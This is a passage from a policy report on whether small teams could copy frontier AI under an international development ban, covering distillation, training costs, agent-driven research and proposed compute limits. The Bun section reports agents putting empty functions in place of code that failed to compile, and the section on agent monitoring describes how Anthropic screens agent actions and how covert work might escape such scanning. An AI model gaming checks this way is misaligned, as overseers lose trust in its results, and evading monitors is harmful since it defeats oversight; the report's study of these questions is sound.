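| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6 | R1 | 79.8 |

Only 54 percent of the solutions used to train s1 were correct, so the model is unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from them. It more likely learned to write out long chains of steps, check them and start again. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later work on the same experiments, takes the success with 1,000 examples as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in the pre-trained weights. Reports that Hugging Face collected in February 2025 also support this view. People had obtained large gains from applying DeepSeek's reinforcement learning to Qwen models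 but not, at that time, from applying it to Meta's Llama 3.

A student model's knowledge also comes mostly from its own pre-training. On the science test GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's distilled 32B model scored 62.1 percent, while R1 scored 71.5 percent. Sky-T1 beat o1-preview on the AIME but trailed it by 18 points on GPQA.

A student model can outperform its teacher on a narrow task. Hugging Face trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions to programming-contest problems and reported that it outperformed R1 on a set of very hard olympiad problems. A developer can also follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher could have found them. Distillation alone brings a developer's model close to the one it copies, and going further requires the developer's own research and compute.

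### Allegations against Chinese developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission. Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms do not allow for competing products. In 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled Claude, using fraudulent accounts to collect its answers on a large scale.

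DeepSeek told the peer reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's web data probably included some text from such models, as most recent web data does. Other critics replied that the American companies had themselves trained on books and websites without asking the owners. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because they can't see the accusers' account records or DeepSeek's training data.

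There is some reason to believe DeepSeek about R1's reasoning. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so there were no full chains to copy, and R1-Zero learned from rules that checked its answers. TinyZero also showed, on a very small scale, that such training produces self-checking without a teacher model. Other models' outputs may still have helped with V3 or with later models. If they did, the small gap between Chinese and American models partly depends on access that the American companies can try to cut off.

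### Rebuilding GPT-2 from nothing

Reproducing a complete model, including its pre-training, is affordable if the model is old enough. The best-documented example is GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has reproduced it several times as a teaching project.

| Date | Training time | Hardware | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 (OpenAI) | 168 hours | 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips | $43,000 |
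| 2024 | 24 hours | 8 H100s | $672 |
| October 2025 | 12 hours | 8 H100s | $288 |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours | 8 H100s | $73 |
| Early 2026 | 2.76 hours | 8 H100s | $66 |

The 2024 figures come from 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes the 12-hour version, which slightly outperformed GPT-2. The fastest time in the table comes from a copy of the project's leaderboard hosted by Mintlify. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's summary that the cost of training GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

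In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy estimated the starting cost by multiplying 32 chips by 168 hours and $8 per chip-hour, using details from a Reddit thread and a model card, not from OpenAI's accounts. Better chips explain part of the fall in cost since then. But every run since 2024 has used the same kind of machine, and training time has still dropped nearly ninefold in less than two years because of better software, data and training methods. The 2024 project may have used a different test of what counts as GPT-2's level, though.

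OpenAI's researchers had to find out whether a model of that size would be worth training. Karpathy knew that it was, had a score to aim for, and could test an idea in an afternoon for under $100. He also took many of the improvements from another public project, in which people had competed to train a small model as fast as possible. The $73 doesn't cover any of that work or his own time.

### Compute used to develop new methods

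Someone has to find a method before others can copy it, and the compute this requires affects whether a small team could do it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the first systematic estimate. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development.

Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, such as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. He added up the compute of every model trained for the paper that introduced each innovation, including ablations. He separately recorded the combined speed of the hardware, because some innovations need many chips but few operations. For example, engineers need only a brief run to test a new way of dividing a model among thousands of GPUs.

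He concluded that about half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer, and about half with no more total compute than GPT-2's training used, roughly 10^21 FLOP. The Transformer was developed on a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

The result for eight H100s is less certain than it looks because 13 of the 36 papers gave no usable hardware figure, including all of those behind DeepSeek's own five innovations. In Barnett's table, 14 of the other 23 used hardware no faster than eight H100s. That is 61 percent of the innovations with a usable figure but only 39 percent of the whole list.

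The newer innovations also took much more compute. Among those that used a significant amount, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, over 60 times the GPT-2 level. One was DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, at 1.2 × 10^23. On eight H100s at 30 percent of peak speed, those experiments would have taken:

t ≈ (1.2 × 10^23) / (8 × 0.3 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months

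Together, DeepSeek's five innovations used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 16 percent of V3's pre-training compute and about 40 percent of the compute for Arcee's Trinity Large.

Barnett points out that his totals are lower bounds on the compute the researchers used. They exclude failed ideas, unpublished trials, earlier research that an innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. The list also leaves out post-training and everything that closed laboratories have kept secret. But researchers with little compute could have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones earlier, so the totals do not show the minimum compute needed.

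### Gains that grow with scale

A small experiment is useful only if its result also holds for a large model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing well-known improvements from a small Transformer one at a time. Most saved less than half of the compute. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold saving, although multiplying the separate savings predicted 21.7-fold. A team that adopts several published improvements should therefore expect a smaller total saving than the individual results imply.

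Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. They measured the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C / f(C) FLOP to match what the old one does with C. If the error falls as C^(−α) with the old method and as C^(−β) with the new one, the gain is:

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

The gain is the same at every scale when α and β are equal, but it grows with compute when β is larger, as they found for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, gives a gain of about 350-fold.

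By this estimate, 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale) came from the Transformer and the switch to DeepMind's "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data. They concluded that progress has helped developers with large budgets much more than those with small ones.

Their largest models had only 29 million parameters. Training one at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of roughly 100,000. Over that range, small errors in α or β would change the result considerably. They also did not test mixtures of experts, better data or reinforcement learning.

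The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Transformer gains most from scale, yet it was among the innovations on Barnett's list that took the least compute to develop, because it was already clearly better in small experiments. Chinchilla required much larger experiments, in which DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP to correct an earlier OpenAI rule that had called for larger models and less data. OpenAI had missed the error partly because the two rules gave similar results within the small range it had tested.

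Practitioners mostly worry about ideas that look good in small tests and then fail at scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google, who have said that many such ideas scale poorly. Arcee may have run into this problem. DeepSeek's method of keeping the experts evenly loaded took the least compute of its five innovations, at 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. It worked in V3 and in Arcee's two smaller models, but Arcee thought it might have caused the collapse in Trinity Large. A small team can find a promising idea on one machine but may need a cluster to learn whether it works at scale.

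### The teams for copying and for discovery

Six to ten people were enough for TinyZero and s1, and about twenty were enough for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3, which needed far more engineering. A group copying a known recipe has to be good at preparing examples, running standard training software and measuring the results honestly. It doesn't need many original ideas, because it knows what the result should look like and can tell from a bad score that it has made a mistake. A group that also copies the pre-training needs more engineers and suppliers, as Arcee did, but it can still take most of its design decisions from papers.

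When a team looking for new methods gets a bad result, it doesn't know whether the idea was bad, there was a bug or the model was too small. It needs researchers who can tell which, enough of them to follow several ideas at once, and compute for the ideas that fail. There is no good estimate of the minimum number of researchers. DeepSeek's 18 core contributors to R1 are probably closer to it than the 148 researchers and engineers on the V3 paper, but those 18 already had V3 and its cluster.

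The months after OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 give some idea of what happens when a leading lab stops publishing. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning but disclosed little else. Muennighoff and colleagues list groups that tried to reproduce the result with tree searches or with several models working together, but none openly reproduced o1's steady improvement with longer thinking. DeepSeek, which could afford its own experiments, matched o1 within about four months. Pan and colleagues had their small version running within days of DeepSeek publishing the method.

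DeepSeek released R1's weights but, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), not the full details of its implementation. Many groups set out to fill the gaps. Because the weights were public, they could run R1 to make their own examples. Without the weights, they would have had to buy answers through DeepSeek's online service, which the company could restrict, or do the reinforcement learning themselves.

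If the leading companies stopped publishing papers and weights altogether, copiers would lose their main source of new methods. Companies developed 29 of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, and universities developed the other seven. Some knowledge would still spread through rumours and departing employees, but small groups would have to do more of their own research and would probably fall further behind each year.

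Secrecy would hinder a group much less if the group only wanted to reach a fixed capability level for which a good recipe is already public. Hobbyists could also keep making old models cheaper to train, as they have with GPT-2. The group's main difficulty would be a failure that no existing paper explains, such as the collapse of Trinity Large's experts. A team with fewer chips or less experience than Arcee might not have overcome that collapse.

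## AI agents in place of engineers

A small team has few people to assign to a problem like the collapse of Trinity Large. By late 2026, it can give much of that work to AI agents, which already write most of the new code at Anthropic. Thirteen people with good agents may therefore be able to do more than Arcee's thirteen did in 2025. How much more depends on which parts of the job agents can do without an expert directing them.

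### Measurements from Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that make the agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires records from inside the laboratories.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most detailed attempt to measure how much AI research is automated. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at level 4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less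 than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

To calculate this, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the level. Anthropic's models therefore graded their own contribution. Generous grading could account for part of the 26 percent, but it doesn't as easily explain the whole rise since February.

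Staff surveys are weaker evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed a survey that Anthropic used in a risk report. It criticized the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted, based on its earlier research, that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, says the figure had risen to 5.7 by November. As eWeek's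 *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, these figures measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI's other figures show that the agents still need human help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

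But agents have taken over the job of helping people fix their experiments. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for this, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. A company of thirty has no such teams to ask, so it may gain more from agents' help than OpenAI does.

A small team would have to pay for its agents, though. At the prices customers pay, OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day, and one at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. For thirty people working 250 days a year, the total would be more than $4.5 million at the median rate and more than $52.5 million at the higher one. The larger sum is more than twice what Arcee spent on all its 2025 models.

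### Porting Bun in 11 days

The most impressive public example of agents replacing engineers is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Bun's creator estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that translating its 535,496 lines would have taken a small team a full year. With Claude, he did it in 11 days in May 2026. For a team of four engineers, a year is about 1,000 working days, compared with his 11 long ones.

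Sumner first tried his method on three files and then applied it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. After this, the compiler found about 16,000 errors, which 64 copies of Claude worked through in parallel. They then repaired whatever still failed Bun's tests, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Anthropic has shipped the result in Claude Code, its programming tool, since June. Willison (2026) supports this, having found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public in his own copy.

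The agents had a lot of help. Sumner had written the first version of Bun, so he knew exactly what the new one should do. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and most of the 11 days watching the output. At one point the agents were undoing each other's work, and at another they put empty functions in place of ones that would not compile. He changed their instructions both times. He also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a model that was not yet on sale.

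Above all, Bun already had tests with about a million checks, so the agents could find out at any moment whether their code worked. Training programs have tests too, but a program can pass all of them and still produce a bad model.

### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work without such checks. The agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using Claude, extra computing for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

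The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial data sets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. Both finished early with more than half of their Claude credit unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

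Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But their verdicts were clear-cut, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, nearly all the same failures appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and the result may not hold for them.

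### Why engineering speeds up more than research

Agents improve their work by trial and error. In well-specified engineering, they can check each attempt with a compiler or a test within minutes and at almost no cost, and many agents can work on separate files at once. Developers can also turn such tasks into RL environments, so models get far more practice at them. For example, agents have beaten human baselines at speeding up the training of a GPT-2-sized model, where every attempt produces a time and an error score.

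Choosing a research direction means predicting the results of experiments that nobody has run. Each experiment may take days on a cluster, and its result can be hard to interpret. Additional agents can propose more ideas, but testing those ideas requires additional chips.

The same division appears in a project of roughly the kind a small team might attempt. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model with 7.39 billion parameters, trained from scratch in China on about 4.8 trillion tokens. Its developers used agents to prepare data, run experiments and manage the cluster.

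C ≈ 6 × (7.39 × 10^9) × (4.8 × 10^12) ≈ 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP

At the speed reported for the main stage, this would take about 100,000 H100 chip-hours, or $300,000 at $3 an hour. Nine core contributors rated how independently the agents had worked. They rated the agents higher on experiments, monitoring and deployment than on designing the network and the learning algorithms, which still depended more on people. There was no comparison team without agents, so the ratings don't show how many people the agents replaced.

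*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. But it also reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. That is a serious weakness for a small team relying on AI agents, because fixing a failed training run is largely debugging.

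### How a partial speed-up affects the total

Suppose agents multiply output by k on a share s of the work, measured by the time it took before agents. That share now takes s/k of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − s, so total output rises by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used for programs that run partly in parallel, gives the total gain when agents speed up only part of the work. If agents make 70 percent of the work five times as fast, the total gain is 1 / (0.3 + 0.14), or about 2.3-fold.

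| Share of work affected (s) | k = 5 | k = 20 | No limit on k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 percent | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 70 percent | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 90 percent | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 4.8 | 17 | 100 |

Once agents are fast, the work left to people limits the overall speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, described by The Decoder, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. Agents would have to take over at least 99 percent of the work for that to happen.

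Claude leads 26 percent of tasks. If those tasks used to take 26 percent of working hours and now took none, output would be only 1.35 times as high. The true gain should be larger, because Claude also speeds up the tasks on which it collaborates. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of this gain. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers whose AI wrote 90 percent of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of very little value.

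Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling of its overall pace. Pistillo and colleagues write that the company expects it may soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", so it had presumably not done so by November 2026. They also cite a METR report that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with AI systems probably contributing. Some of the faster improvement must be due to Anthropic's workforce, which grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

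### Agents and the size of a small team

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many people agents can replace. A group following a published recipe does mostly well-specified work. If agents do 70 percent of that work five times as fast, the group needs 44 percent of the human hours, and six people could do what Arcee's thirteen did. In a group looking for new methods, agents might do 40 percent of the work. At the same speedup, the group would need 68 percent of the hours, or about 100 people in place of the 148 researchers and engineers on the DeepSeek-V3 paper.

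The shares and the fivefold gain are guesses, and the saving would be smaller if Arcee's engineers already used agents, which they may have. Six people would also have to cover distributed training, data, post-training and evaluation, and at least one of them must be able to tell when an agent's confident explanation of a loss spike is wrong. Copying a model like Trinity Large in late 2026 would probably take five to ten good people, with a rented cluster and purchased data.

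Agents would not have shortened Trinity Large's 33-day training run or let it use fewer than 2,048 chips. They also increase demand for computing. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's chip supply had also grown significantly.

### Who controls the agents

The strongest agents run on their makers' servers, so a covert project that used them would depend on companies that can watch its work and close its account. Scher notes that many AI companies already scan users' requests and models' answers. He expects that companies could easily add forbidden AI research to their list of banned uses, but would find it much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the scanning covers everything.

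Anthropic's checks on its own agents show that such monitoring can work on a very large scale. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, but only about 50 reach a human. These systems look for dangerous behaviour by agents, and forbidden research may be harder to pick out among the ordinary machine-learning work of thousands of customers.

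Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. In the cases with published scores or estimates, the best open models trailed the frontier by roughly three to ten months. If that holds for agent work, then by about March 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good as the one that ported Bun. Under a development ban, a covert project could keep using the models already released, though running them would take up some chips that it would otherwise use for training.

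### When only compute is needed

Scher argues that inspectors will learn much less from monitoring researchers once AI systems can do frontier research. Today a group needs both specialists and chips for this research, so inspectors can look for either. After automation, he writes, "only compute is needed". AI systems are easier to copy than people and harder to find, but monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections.

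He therefore considers ways to keep such systems from being built or spreading. An agreement might limit code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. But he acknowledges that no current test can prove that a model lacks an ability.

Agents had not reached that point by late 2026. Anthropic found no part of its research that ran without people, and the agents in the two NeurIPS tests could not judge whether their own work was good enough. But a group that copies a known recipe has fewer such judgements to make, so its need for specialists could largely disappear sooner. It would still need someone to get the chips and decide what to train. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies expect AI to develop its successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. If the companies are even roughly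 right, an agreement that relies on the scarcity of experts would have to be enforced another way within a few years.

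## A 10^24 FLOP limit: fixed danger levels and a moving frontier

If experts stop being scarce, a development ban has to rely on limiting compute, and the main proposals already do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a complete draft of such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces the agreement.

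| Activity | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | free |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | needs approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of older models | banned |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | must be registered and in a monitored facility |

To get approval, a developer would have to show the coalition its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list.

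Scher and colleagues call the numbers their best guess. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so they set the ban's threshold slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. The separate limit on post-training covers existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released many of them. The coalition could not stop people from running those models, but it could try to prevent large changes to them.

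The cluster limit follows from the training limits. With 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find.

### Rival limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with three other proposals that name a limit: a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table's last column gives the cost of renting H100s for a final run exactly at the limit, assuming 30 percent of peak speed and $3 an hour per GPU.

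| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above | Ban above | Rent at the ban limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | $2.8 million |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | not specified | 10^25 FLOP | $28 million |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | $2.8 billion |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | $2.8 billion |

Arcee's and DeepSeek's large models fall between the two lowest limits. Trinity Large used 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, V4-Flash 2.5 × 10^24 and V3 3.3 × 10^24. Pre-training V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24, and its post-training may have brought the total above 10^25. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, would have needed a licence under the two most permissive proposals, but neither would have banned it.

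Miotti and Aguirre would also limit the computing speed of a cluster. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for clusters equivalent to about 100 H100s or more, and ban those above about 10,000. Aguirre's thresholds are ten times higher. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have needed a licence under both plans.

Few organizations could pay for a run of 10^27 FLOP, so a ban at that level is much easier to enforce than one at 10^24. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls over time, so a limit has to fall too to keep covering the same capability.

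### Relative and fixed danger

How much it matters if a small team breaks such a limit depends on what makes a model dangerous. A model's danger may depend on how it compares with the best models and defences of the day. If so, a small team that always trails the frontier by a year would be a limited threat. Software attacks partly fit this view, because a model that finds flaws in programs does less harm if the programs' owners have already used a better model to find and fix them.

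The other possibility is that danger starts at a fixed capability level. If a model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon, it stays dangerous even when somebody else has a better one. On this view, a team that never reaches the frontier can still train a dangerous model, and more teams reach that level every year.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show how the same technical progress leads to both situations. They write a model's performance as:

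performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. An improvement in either function lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also gives every developer more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. They adapted both terms from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), a paper about AI systems that need less training data.

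The access effect can be very large. Training a program to classify photographs in the ImageNet collection with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a large investor benefits from the same progress. In Pilz and colleagues' example, the large investor discovers a dangerous capability first, followed by a mid-sized company and then an individual. By then, the large investor has a much better model. Smaller groups catch up fully only if the task has a ceiling, as with reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s.

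Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use their advantage to build defences before a capability spreads. They doubt that this would work everywhere, because in some fields attack may be far easier than defence.

A development ban would also weaken the argument from relative danger. Law-abiding companies would have to stop improving their models, and only groups that broke the rules would still gain from the performance effect. A covert project would start far behind the best permitted models, but it could eventually catch up and pass them. Defenders would still have far more chips to run existing models, and they could use the pause to fix weaknesses. Scher and colleagues think it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but they expect AI systems to be capable of attacking those systems for a period before that work is finished.

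### Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain

The most widely used estimate, from a 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers of pre-training from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example based on this rate: if a model needed 10,000 H100s in 2022, developers could train an equally good one with about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also provide about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar as they did the year before, so the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of nearly 4 each year.

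Other estimates are similar or higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and another study's estimate of 3× for open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models from different years on one scale and finds rates higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's opinion piece *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a researcher who has produced some of these estimates, gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×.

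The highest of the main estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which Scher's institute also published. Its author took models from 2023 to 2025 and grouped them by their score on the Artificial Analysis index. For each score, the author picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and measured how fast that minimum fell:

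yearly gain = (C_1 / C_2)^(1 / (t_2 − t_1))

Here C_1 and C_2 are the training compute of an earlier and a later model that reach the same score, and t_1 and t_2 are their release dates in years. When more than two models reached the same score, the author fitted a line through all of them. The median gain was 16× a year, and a weighted average across score levels was 57×. Individual levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000×, so the method is very sensitive to which models are in the data. The author forecast a gain of 20× for the next year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 200×.

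Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. The 3× estimate leaves out post-training, which has improved a lot since 2023, while the 16× and 60× estimates include it. Those two estimates also measure how quickly followers catch up, and followers can train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training compute.

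The estimate also depends on the starting model. Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Ho's co-authors, objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had largely determined the result, since both had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without them, the estimates were 16× and 44×, and Shah accepted that he had overstated the point. His objection is still partly valid. An update of DeepSeek-V3 from about the same time came within two points of Grok 3 with a hundredth of the compute, so a comparison that starts with Grok 3 can count a difference between two companies as progress over time. Epoch AI describes a related problem with an earlier paper, which assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given date. Correcting for this might cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

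Shah also pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and that reasoning models move part of the compute from training to use. He still agreed that 3× is too low for followers. He forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2, an update of V3, would fall by a factor of about 13 within a year, from 3.8 × 10^24 to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Finally, some gains depend on using more compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that measured progress would have been much slower if training runs had not kept growing. A covert project limited to small runs would therefore benefit less from new methods that help only in large ones. It would still have the Transformer, which saves a lot of compute even well below 10^24 FLOP.

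### From 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^25 FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the time until it reaches 10^24 is:

t = log(10) / log(g)

For a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today, the time is three times as long. The 6× rate in the table is between the lower estimates and Epoch AI's best guess.

| Yearly gain | Years from 10^25 to 10^24 | Years from 10^27 to 10^24 |
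| --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 16× | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly to leave a margin for such progress. Even at 3× a year, that margin is probably gone. A run of 10^24 FLOP in October 2026 should do as well as one of 3.6 × 10^24 in August 2025, which is slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. To cover the same capability, the cluster limit would also have to fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and 2 after two years.

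The fastest rates are unlikely to last under a ban, because the leaders would stop producing stronger models for others to learn from. A rate nearer 3× or 6× seems more realistic for a capability that no model had before the ban. The faster rates are more plausible for a capability that existing models already have, but in that case a group might not need to train a model at all.

### The open-weight lag

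A group can often download a model that it could not train itself. The best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by roughly three to ten months, and estimates differ even for a single model. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier, but V4-Pro came within a point of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index about eight months after GPT-5's release. The index's margin of error could explain nearly two of those months.

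If a ban began with a gap of this size, anyone could already have a model about as good as the best model from less than a year earlier. The gap would also continue to matter unless the ban covered many countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the American frontier in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next group would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

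The draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP leaves some room to improve downloaded models. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1-Zero took at most about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, so a similar run would be below the limit. It might still need approval, which is required from 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning s1 took at most a 400th of that threshold and would have needed no approval. Such training would improve a model's reasoning more than its knowledge.

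### Slower research under a ban

The efficiency estimates come from years in which thousands of people worked on AI openly and often published their results. The draft agreement would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train or much more capable, and it provides for checks on researchers. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He expects fear of prison, loss of investment and social disapproval to keep most people away.

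The effect on efficiency depends on how closely progress follows effort. One simple assumption is that the speed of progress is proportional to s^k, where s is the remaining share of effort:

t = log(10) / (s^k × log(g))

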